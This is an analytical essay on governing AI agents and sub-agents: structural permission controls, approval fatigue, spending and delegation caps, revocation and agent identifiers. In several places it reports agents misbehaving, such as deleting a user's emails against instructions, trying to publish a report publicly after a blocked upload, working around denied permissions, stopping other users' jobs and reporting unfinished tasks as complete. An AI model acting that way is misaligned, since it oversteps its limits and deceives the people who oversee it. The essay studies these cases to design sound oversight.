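A company can write "ask before logging in to a new site" into the system prompt, or it can withhold the password until a person releases it. IMDA recommends the second approach, especially for riskier actions. Such structural controls use software outside the model to block a tool call. A prompt instruction works only if the model follows it, and different users will word it differently.

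Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it deleted her emails and didn't stop when she told it to. This seems to be the OpenClaw incident that Desai and Riedl mention. If the email program had refused deletions without a confirmation click, it would not have mattered whether the agent followed her instruction.

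Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, places unusually strict structural controls on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps both expense claims and the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or account numbers, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them. This is the company's own account, again published by IMDA. Payroll suits the method because the same task recurs every month.

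Structural controls are harder to set up when an agent has many tools, because the software needs information about what each tool can do. Yan built a program that uses a language model to label tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then applies the user's rules. On 100 previously unseen tools, its labels for what a tool does exactly matched the human ones in 69% of cases, and it identified the main action correctly in 90%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so results on ordinary ones might be better. Still, if a program labels a tool that deletes files as harmless, a strict rule about deletion won't apply to that tool.

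An agent may also reach the same result by a route that nobody blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for other ways to proceed after a user denies permission, and that they can exceed their task while staying within their permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and a second AI model that reviews Claude's actions blocked the attempt. IMDA accepts such model-based checks where fixed rules cannot describe the risk well. It also recommends that the software refuse an action by default if the person who should approve it cannot be reached.

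### How many approvals one person can handle

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and the manager needs three minutes to consider a request properly. If 2% of the actions need approval, the manager receives 20 requests and spends an hour on them. If 20% do, the manager receives 200 requests, which would take ten hours. A manager with only one hour available can spend 18 seconds on each.

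The agent's reliability makes this worse because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. If 199 of the 200 requests are fine, the manager soon learns that approving is nearly always correct, and the one bad request probably looks like the others.

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on this. It had a commercial reason to do so, since it was about to make auto mode the default in its coding agent. In auto mode, an AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode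 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. But Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests, though this alone proves little because most requests are presumably harmless. In contrast, they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for whole tasks. This suggests that people exercise judgment when they have fewer, more meaningful decisions to make, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

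Yan's experiment tested people without a software background. Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, a second left the review to a model, and a third began by setting standing rules (allow, ask or never). The third group did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved many of the actions they should have refused. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, 133 had a person's approval, so careless "allow" rules were not the reason it did worst.

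By these figures, the people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks and participants differed, so the comparison is loose. The studies also differed in how often bad requests appeared. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Real managers rarely see bad requests, so their situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

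Unclear requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review played a part in the trouble in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files (some involved both). For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it approves everything inside the script. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, attaches a plain-language explanation to complex commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

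To detect reviewers who approve requests without checking them, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take. Few overrides and very short response times may be signs of rubber-stamping. The company could spot the problem from the manager's response time of 18 seconds a request. The override rate is harder to interpret, because a reviewer of a very good agent should rarely override it. The company would learn more by occasionally planting a bad request, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the manager catches. An auditor could also ask for that figure.

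Automated review can reduce the number of approval requests, but it misses some dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 11% of them. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with commands written to evade it, and 7% still got through after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

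Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight that suits their risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 14 binds the system provider, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people. Neither article classifies actions or sets a general rule about which ones need approval. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The Act waives this requirement for some police and border control uses.

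These duties, like the Act's other high-risk duties, are binding law but do not apply yet. They will cover agents that screen job applicants. According to IMDA, the recruitment software company X0PA already leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters, and trains them to expect errors such as misreading an unusual career path.

Awareness of automation bias probably does little to prevent it. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and most still approved the dangerous command. A provider that wants its oversight to work, and not just to comply formally, would do better to limit the number of approval requests and measure how many bad ones people catch.

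### Limits for software that acts too fast for approval

Some software acts too quickly for people to approve each action. US financial regulators address this problem in securities trading with a binding rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar trading system. Ordinary orders need no human approval, but firms must have automatic checks that block certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would push a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. In general, the broker must control these checks itself and can't leave them to the customer whose trading program they restrain.

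The law firm Seward & Kissel explains that the rule is meant to protect other market participants and the financial system, as well as the broker. The first enforcement case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a financial firm in New Jersey. In late July 2012, Knight made a mistake installing new code in its order-routing software, which still contained an old function that the firm no longer meant to use. When the market opened on August 1, some orders triggered this function, which could not detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders.

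According to the SEC's order, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while trying to process 212 small customer orders. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight lost over $460 million, which brought it to the edge of bankruptcy.

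Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automated emails that pointed to an error in the router, Finance Magnates reports, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts. The firm also had a risk-monitoring tool, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that it was not connected to order entry, so trading continued after Knight had exceeded its own capital limit. A connected limit could have stopped the orders before anyone understood what was wrong. The SEC had adopted its rule two years earlier, so the case also shows that firms might not comply with such a rule until someone enforces it.

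For agents, the most useful part of the rule is the limit on totals. A weekly limit of $10,000 would stop a run of $900 glove orders after eleven, even though each order is far below the $5,000 cap. The company should set that limit in its ordering software or at its bank, where the agent can't change it. Caps on the number of emails sent or records deleted work the same way, and none of these limits takes up the manager's time.

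According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that credit ceilings, computing quotas and shutdown mechanisms can keep agents under control, and that warnings of catastrophe are therefore often overstated. Ceilings and quotas work well for things that software can count, but they are much less useful against one email that reveals a confidential price or one login with someone else's password.

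## Writing rules for sub-agents

A $5,000 cap on a purchasing agent's orders restrains its sub-agents only if the company's software applies the cap to them too. The number of sub-agents can depend heavily on the model. When *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested models on accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its attempts, with an average of 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in only 12 to 13%. A company that switches models may therefore end up with many more sub-agents without having decided to.

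### How a parent agent starts a sub-agent

A model starts a sub-agent by making a tool call. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares how coding agents do this. OpenAI's Codex CLI gives its model tools to start a sub-agent, send it input, wait for it, resume it and close it, and the model decides when to use them and what to request. In OpenCode, the model can only choose among specialists that the developers defined in advance, each with its own tool permissions. It is easier to write rules for OpenCode's design because the developers decide what each kind of sub-agent may do before any of them runs.

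When the purchasing agent needs quotes, the surrounding software opens a new conversation with a model, the sub-agent, and gives it a task, usually a few lines written by the parent agent. The software supplies credentials, such as an email password or a token that opens a database. It may also provide some memory, in a shared folder or a copy of the parent's notes. The sub-agent works on its own and returns a result.

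A sub-agent usually doesn't see the parent agent's conversation. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing what a model has in view, explains that the parent doesn't see the sub-agent's intermediate steps either, so that they don't fill up the parent's limited working space. For example, if the manager told the purchasing agent never to mention one supplier's price to another, the sub-agent gets that instruction only if the purchasing agent repeats it. The purchasing agent then receives a table of prices but not the emails the prices came from.

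A sub-agent can have more authority than its task requires. In the simplest case, the software gives it all the parent's credentials, so a sub-agent that needs only a browser and an email account can also place orders. A sub-agent may also have permissions that its parent lacks. AEGIS's *Delegation and Principal Chains* (2026), an independent draft specification with no official standing, uses the term "authority laundering" for when an agent uses a sub-agent with broader permissions to get something forbidden done.

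A permission granted to a sub-agent can even extend to its parent agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), background sub-agents in Anthropic's coding agent show their permission requests in the user's main session. If the user grants one for longer than a single call, the grant applies to the whole session, including the parent agent, so a user who means to give one sub-agent access to a tool may give it to all of them.

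Responsibility also blurs when agents pass on instructions without questioning them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations to describe the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. The paper warns that in a long delegation chain, each agent may pass on a slightly wrong request because it breaks no explicit rule.

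### No more authority than the parent

The most widely proposed rule is that a sub-agent never has more authority than its parent. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives an exact version. Each agent holds a grant that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may use, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send output to, and how many further levels of delegation it may start. The software issues a grant to a sub-agent only if

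operations(sub-agent) ⊆ operations(parent),

and likewise for purpose, data and destinations, while the number of remaining levels must be strictly smaller. For example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may send its output to the user or to internal systems. It can start a formatting sub-agent that sends output only to the user. If it asks for one that can also post to an outside web address, the software refuses before the sub-agent's model has even seen the task.

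The check has to run outside the model. *L3M* (2026) describes a verifiable agent runtime that looks up the parent agent's grant in a ledger and refuses any request that exceeds it, rather than trimming the request to fit. Refusing seems better because a parent agent that unknowingly gets a weaker sub-agent may plan as if it had the one it requested.

Two sub-agents can together leak a confidential price even if each stays within its parent's authority, for example if one reads the contract archive and the other emails suppliers. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations of actions, which the software checks against everything that has happened in the session. Each sub-agent inherits its parent's restrictions, along with any new ones, and cannot remove them.

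Muruaga tested the whole design by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a model that had already been manipulated. On the benchmark AgentDojo, data theft succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without the controls and in none with them. The controls also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The test ran six checks together, so these figures don't show how much the limit on sub-agents contributed. The guarantee against harmful combinations holds only if someone has listed them all.

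The rule also has to define which permissions count. AEGIS limits only the authority a sub-agent inherits and lets it hold independent permissions, provided the software evaluates the combined effect. A stricter rule would count every permission the sub-agent can use for the task. That would stop laundering but also rule out much ordinary specialisation. A payroll agent is useful to a purchasing agent because it can look up things the purchasing agent can't. In such cases the company could let the specialist answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether an employee is entitled to safety gloves, and return nothing else.

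### Tasks an agent may not pass on

Some tasks should not be delegated to sub-agents. Anthony MacFarland maps agents that start sub-agents onto ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in organisations, and includes "non-delegable authority" among the controls that the standard can already support. For the purchasing agent, the obvious candidates are actions that only a person may take, such as signing a two-year contract, since an agent can't delegate a power it should not have.

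Rules for sub-agents can also cover who approves their requests. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, every request for review goes to the human at the top, and a parent agent can't approve its own sub-agent's requests. Otherwise a company could satisfy a rule on human approval with two agents that approve each other's requests. AESP also requires the human to sign a certificate for each new sub-agent, which is workable for three sub-agents but would take more than four hours for 84, at three minutes each. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an even stricter rule, under which a delegation is valid only if several people authorise it. That seems worth the trouble only for rare and dangerous tasks.

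Rules can forbid an agent to delegate the choice of a sub-agent, or even to make that choice itself. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to do a job but unable to judge whether another agent can be trusted with it. They propose separate permissions for granting permissions, and an outside check where the agent's judgment isn't good enough.

Withholding a tool can enforce these bans if the forbidden task corresponds to that tool. No single tool corresponds to "negotiating contracts". An agent could ask one sub-agent to draft terms, another to email them and a third to record the supplier's acceptance, and none of them would have negotiated a contract on its own. The ban has to apply to the step that makes the contract binding, such as sending an acceptance.

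### Caps on depth, number, lifetime and spending

Suppose the purchasing agent may spend $500 on glove samples, each agent may start four others, and the chain may go three levels deep. This allows up to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. If each inherits the $500 permission, together they can spend $42,500, whereas one shared budget would limit their total spending to $500.

In general, if each agent may start b others and the tree goes d levels below the first agent, the number of agents is

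N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1),

for any b above 1. If each agent inherits a spending permission s, the exposure is N × s. With one shared budget B, it is B, whatever N is. For b = 4 and $500, the figures are:

| Levels below the first agent | Agents | Exposure if each inherits $500 | Exposure with one $500 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $2,500 | $500 |
| 2 | 21 | $10,500 | $500 |
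| 3 | 85 | $42,500 | $500 |
| 4 | 341 | $170,500 | $500 |
| 5 | 1,365 | $682,500 | $500 |

Adding a level of depth can add more agents than letting each agent start one more. If each agent starts four others, three levels produce a total of 85 agents. Raising four to five increases the total to 156, while adding a fourth level instead increases it to 341. Claude Code allows three levels by default and AESP five. Claude Code enforces its limit by withholding the tool that starts sub-agents from agents at the maximum depth, which is simple and hard to evade.

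A cap on the number of agents is a poor way to limit spending. If an agent may spend $500 and each of its 20 sub-agents inherits that permission, the 21 agents can spend $10,500 in total. To keep the total to $500, the company would have to forbid sub-agents altogether. A cap may also not cover every sub-agent. Claude Code's default cap is 20 sub-agents at a time, but its handbook lists resumed sub-agents among the exceptions, and the cap doesn't apply at all in one of its modes. A limit on how many sub-agents run at once also doesn't limit how many run over a day.

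A shared budget needs a ledger that the agents can't write to. In AESP, the software sets aside a sub-agent's limit from what its parent has left and also deducts each payment from the parent's budget. L3M lends computing budget in a similar way, refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan to the parent when the sub-agent ends. The ledger must check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step. Otherwise, two sub-agents that check at the same moment can both find the same $500 available and spend $1,000 in total.

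A shared budget can also delay the work, because one sub-agent may spend it all before the others begin. Splitting it equally among 85 agents would give each $5.88, which probably won't buy a sample. It makes more sense for the parent agent to divide the budget and reclaim any unspent money.

If 85 agents send ten emails each, suppliers receive 850 emails even though the agents have spent none of their budget. So agents have to share caps on emails, deletions and computing time as well as on money. A cap on the number of agents is still useful for what the shared caps don't cover, such as keeping the group small enough for a person to supervise. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a manager's span of control, and note that the right number depends on the task and on how serious mistakes would be.

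Lifetime limits deal with sub-agents that outlast their purpose. AEGIS would give every delegation an expiry date no later than the parent's. L3M can restrict a parent agent to sub-agents that end when the call that started them returns. A deadline can cut a sub-agent off halfway through an order, so some systems let it wrap up first. Google's Gemini CLI, for instance, gives a sub-agent one last turn to produce its output when its time runs out.

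### Records of parentage and revocation

AEGIS would attach the whole delegation chain to the record of every action: the agent that acted, each agent above it, and the organisation at the top. Each delegation would also state its purpose, the powers it passes on and when it expires. An auditor could then find out months later on whose authority a sub-agent had read a particular file. This works only if each running agent has an identifier that others can check.

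A record of which agent created a sub-agent can usually settle who authorised it, but doesn't limit what the sub-agent can do, and is much less reliable for deciding which agent caused a harm. Muruaga notes that OAuth, a common standard for granting access to online accounts, can already record a chain of acting parties, but the access granted doesn't narrow as it passes down the chain. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of them.

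If the company withdraws the purchasing agent's authority, the sub-agents should lose theirs too. Otherwise the one that collects quotes may keep emailing suppliers for a parent that no longer exists. In L3M, ending an agent ends everything below it. AEGIS makes this the default but lets a company exempt a sub-agent if the company declares and justifies the exemption when it delegates. An exemption could make sense for a sub-agent that monitors a refrigerated warehouse. But a rule should probably allow exemptions only when stopping the sub-agent would be dangerous, since convenience would justify almost any exemption.

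Revocation is technically straightforward when every sub-agent depends on a short-lived token that its software must keep renewing. It fails if the sub-agent has copied a password or if its token still works when nobody can reach the central ledger. Revocation also can't recall an email the sub-agent has already sent.

### Why nobody in a team checks the result

Permission rules limit what a sub-agent can do, but they don't ensure that any agent looks at the result as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the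 agents had to choose between the two requirements.

The experiment covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each set-up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five points and one point for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

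Much of the sepsis gap came from what the paper calls diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams did their own parts but were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's detection rate was 24 points higher than the team's, and accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. For the recommender, this explanation held up consistently with only one model.

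A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. Making one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy was to have both a safety lead and a written safety specification from the project manager. On the recommender, this combination brought four of the five models to within a few points of the single agent.

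This suggests that requiring every agent in a chain to watch for harm would achieve little, and that requiring one agent, or one person, to check the final result would be better. But a safety lead that can change everything is hard to reconcile with the rule that sub-agents get only narrow permissions. A company could let the lead alter or block the team's work without giving the lead access to outside systems. The evidence is limited to Claude models and invented tasks, and the model that labelled the transcripts was shown how each run had ended. A high safety score also partly means that the software was more likely to spend money on treatment.

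*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. These agents are peers, not sub-agents, but a sub-agent faces the same coordination problem when it deals with other companies' agents. In 77 scenarios across four settings, the study compared separate agents with one coordinator that served everyone. In the setting where researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

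Permissions also contributed, since every agent could stop anyone's jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where agents did this usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so an operator who looked only at total output might miss the problem.

The remedy that worked depended on the setting. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference for group food orders and bookings. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its waiting messages did help there. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with this check and 46% without it. At the clinic, firmer instructions about urgent bookings raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's.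 A law that prescribed one structure for every team would therefore be a mistake, but a law could require deployers to test the whole team.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes failures under rougher conditions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with, and often tried to break, agents that had email, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, passed unsafe practices on to other agents and, in several cases, reported unfinished tasks as complete. AEGIS describes two of the cases as production failures, but the agents ran in an isolated laboratory set-up, and the study did not measure how often such failures happen. False reports are a particular problem for delegation, because a parent agent often has only the report to go on.

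### Agents from several companies

The last of the usual rules is that the original deployer stays responsible, however long the chain. AEGIS requires the party at the top to remain accountable for every action below. Technically, this needs only the record of which agent created which. The rule is also easy to apply when all the agents belong to the manufacturer, because suppliers are the only others in the chain who could be blamed.

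Writing these rules gets harder when the chain includes agents from other companies. Suppose the sub-agent that collects quotes calls a price-checking agent from a second company, which calls a data-gathering agent from a third. Each makes up to four attempts when it gets no answer, which is a reasonable setting for any one of them. But together they can send a small wholesaler's website up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests for every price the manufacturer wants, a total that nobody chose. With a few thousand products, the site goes down for a day.

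The wholesaler could not use Anthony MacFarland's controls to work out whom to sue. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, reviews the American doctrines that might help. Product-liability law has rules for companies that assemble a product from other companies' parts, but they are based on the assumption that someone picked the parts in advance, and here an agent picked them while it was running. The doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' acts requires a principal who authorised the act. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but they need evidence of what each contributed, and the companies may not have logged the exchanges between their agents.

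She also argues that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the companies loses the autonomy defence. That seems too pessimistic, because the statute could cover all three. But it leaves open how they would share the damages.

Her post proposes a log at every handoff between agents, a shared way to identify agents, and a rule for dividing liability. Under one version of that rule, courts would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer shows otherwise. It would again be simpler for the wholesaler if the deployer had to compensate it, and the manufacturer could have forbidden its agent to hire others. That duty should come with a right to the other companies' logs, which the manufacturer would need to recover part of the money.

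### What current law and guidance cover

No binding law in force in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Singapore appears to name sub-agents. The AI Act, SB 53 and AB 316 don't mention them. General legal duties still apply, so a company can't avoid data-protection law by having a sub-agent read personal data.

Singapore's IMDA gives the clearest official guidance. It describes a supervisor agent that calls specialist agents as tools, and notes that a company can then define each agent's tools and permissions separately. IMDA's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

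In the EU, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 come closest. Nugteren explains that the guidelines would treat linked components as one AI system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A provider could not avoid the high-risk duties by splitting a recruitment agent into five sub-agents that each look harmless. The guidelines are still a draft, and they wouldn't cover separately controlled agents that share no high-risk purpose.

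The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers also lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies to test for. Nugteren objects that tests of a single model can't detect behavior that emerges only when models interact. In an experiment she cites, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. But the experiment was about attackers who combine models on purpose, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary teams of models go wrong.

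### Are caps arbitrary?

Three levels and twenty sub-agents are arbitrary limits, and a low cap can hinder good work. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. A legal limit of twenty might have prevented that result without making anyone safer.

One reply is that much delegation brings no benefit. In APEX-Accounting, the scores of the two models that delegated most, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, changed by less than one point when testers ran them in different surrounding software. The paper attributes heavy delegation to model preference rather than better performance. This finding covers only accounting tasks, so it doesn't show that delegation is unhelpful in mathematics.

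LCM replaces the depth cap with a requirement that an agent delegate only part of its task. This prevents an endless chain in which every agent passes the same job to the next and none does any work. No runaway delegation occurred in LCM's own evaluation, even though there was no fixed depth limit. But the requirement only guarantees that the chain ends eventually. A large job can still be divided many times, and each piece can come with permission to spend.

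*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) gives the best answer to the objection. It would leave the number of sub-agents uncapped as long as they can't affect anything outside a sandbox, a closed environment such as a copy of the company's files with no network access. Computing costs would still need a budget. When a sub-agent asks to do something irreversible, the software estimates the risk of that action and deducts it from the total risk allowed for the whole task. If the estimates are sound, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the tree stays below that total, however many sub-agents there are.

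Wang also shows why the number of agents with authority matters more than the total number of agents. Suppose each agent with authority starts four others and has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If one new agent in eight receives authority, Wang's formulas put the chance of a disaster in the whole tree of agents at about 0.2%. If one in four does, so that each agent with authority produces one more on average, the chance is about 5%. If half do, it is about 91%, and making each agent safer barely reduces it because the tree can keep growing forever. Real trees stop growing at some point, so the 91% figure is an extreme case.

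The scheme depends on risk estimates that may be hard to get. In Wang's example, a monitor is right on average across all sub-agents, but half of them are harmless and the other half carry twice the average risk. If the parent agent keeps choosing the risky half, the actual risk is double what the monitor reports. Wang tested the idea only in mathematics and simulations. For now, a company can apply the simpler part of it by letting sub-agents read and draft freely in a sandbox and putting caps on those that can pay, send or delete.

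Agents hired from outside are harder to control, because the company's software can't count the sub-agents that another company's agent starts. A shared budget still limits the fee, and the company can refuse to pass on any password, but beyond that it relies on what the other company tells it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it hired and send a signed report back up the chain, with a third party certifying that it monitors properly. But a supplier may not want to reveal its own suppliers, and it has an interest in a favourable report. AEGIS would record each delegation between companies and apply the stricter of their two policies, but it leaves the full rules to a later version and calls this the hardest problem in delegation. For now, a deployer might allow its agents to hire outside agents only from an approved list, under contracts that forbid them to delegate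 further without permission.

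## Identifying agents and monitoring what they do

A company that lets its agents hire only from an approved list must be able to recognise the agents on it. The small wholesaler whose website went down under price checks also needed to identify agents, in its case the ones visiting its site. Its server recorded every request, but the records didn't show that the requests came from three companies' agents or that a glove buyer had triggered them. Such traffic is no longer unusual. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July report by the internet company Cloudflare that over half of internet traffic is now non-human.

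### What an identifier has to do

An agent identifier is a checkable label that links a running agent to the party responsible for it. Anyone can copy a name, so the responsible company's software signs each of the agent's requests with a secret key held by the company. The recipient checks this digital signature, which no one can produce without the secret key, against a public key listed for the company.

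Hadfield and colleagues, whose proposals draw on an August 2026 workshop, want agents to have identifiers mainly because people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. Investigators eventually traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI. They might not be able to trace a criminal's agent, or one that no person directs.

Agents are harder to identify than people because developers can fork them into different versions, clone them or merge them. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Suppose the IT department copies the purchasing agent for a second factory. If both copies use the same identifier, a supplier that blocks one for placing false orders also blocks the other. If the new copy gets its own identifier with no link to the old one, it starts with a clean record.

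*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this second problem identity shedding and compares it to the use of shell companies. It proposes non-transferable identities, so that an agent's history and any sanctions stay attached when its owner redeploys it. But a deployer could still delete the agent and register another. Attaching the record to the deployer as well would help, since a company is harder to replace than an agent, although a determined fraudster can set up a new company.

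Each sub-agent's identifier also has to show its parent agent. No registry could process an application for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds, so it seems more practical to register the purchasing agent once and let the company's software number the agents below it. If the purchasing agent is PA-1, its seventh sub-agent would be PA-1.7. A supplier could then refuse that sub-agent alone, or PA-1 and everything below it. This relies on the company's software to number every sub-agent, because outsiders may be unable to detect any it leaves out.

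### Notices, pseudonyms and registers

Only one of these designs is already law: Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be notified when they are dealing with AI. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, the European Commission's guidance on this article includes agents as an example and places the notice at the start of the first interaction. An agent that deals only with other machines doesn't need to give notice. The notice also doesn't reveal whose agent it is, so it wouldn't help the wholesaler, whose website dealt with the agents automatically.

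Hadfield and colleagues propose an identifier for AI agents that works like a licence plate. An agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, registers the agent with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier. A wholesaler selling to the agent can use software to confirm that the identifier exists without learning the principal's name. If something goes wrong, the wholesaler asks the registry to trace the identifier to the principal. Hadfield and colleagues call these identifiers "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each counterparty sees a different one, so two suppliers can't combine their records of the same buyer.

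For riskier transactions, the registry would also hold an agent profile listing the models behind the agent, the tests those models have undergone, the agent's principal, what the agent may do, and who approved that. A counterparty could ignore all this, check only that an identifier exists, or, with the agent's permission, query particular items.

Because the proposal needs no new law or government body, it is easy to start, but companies can also ignore it. Perplexity declined to label its shopping assistant's requests because Amazon would have used the label to block them. Companies will probably adopt a voluntary identifier only where it gets their agents something they would otherwise be refused, such as a supplier's trade prices.

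If a public register published names, nobody would need to ask a private registry for them. China's Implementation Opinions explore a registration platform that might be such a register, though they don't require anyone to register. If competitors could search the platform, they might learn which agents the manufacturer uses and what for.

Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) proposes three tiers of registration for agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and offers legal protections as an incentive to register. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees payment of claims up to a set amount, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. The bond would sit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when set conditions are met. Such a program can't determine on its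 own whether an agent broke into a portal, so payment from the bond depends on the dispute procedure.

Werbach uses limited liability as an incentive and lets courts set it aside for abuse. This is risky in the middle tier. If a company could cap its liability by registering there, the wholesaler that spent $60,000 investigating a break-in might recover less than it would under ordinary law, with no bond to make up the difference. Legislators who offer limited liability should therefore require the bond or insurance in return.

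| Design | What the wholesaler learns | Help in recovering a loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 notice | Nothing, if only its software dealt with the agent | None | Binding in the EU |
| Pseudonymous identifier | That someone has registered the agent, and who if the registry traces it | Someone to sue | Proposed |
| Public register | Possibly the deployer's name | Possibly someone to sue | China is exploring a platform |
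| Werbach's full registration | That the agent is registered and bonded | A bond and a dispute procedure | Proposed |

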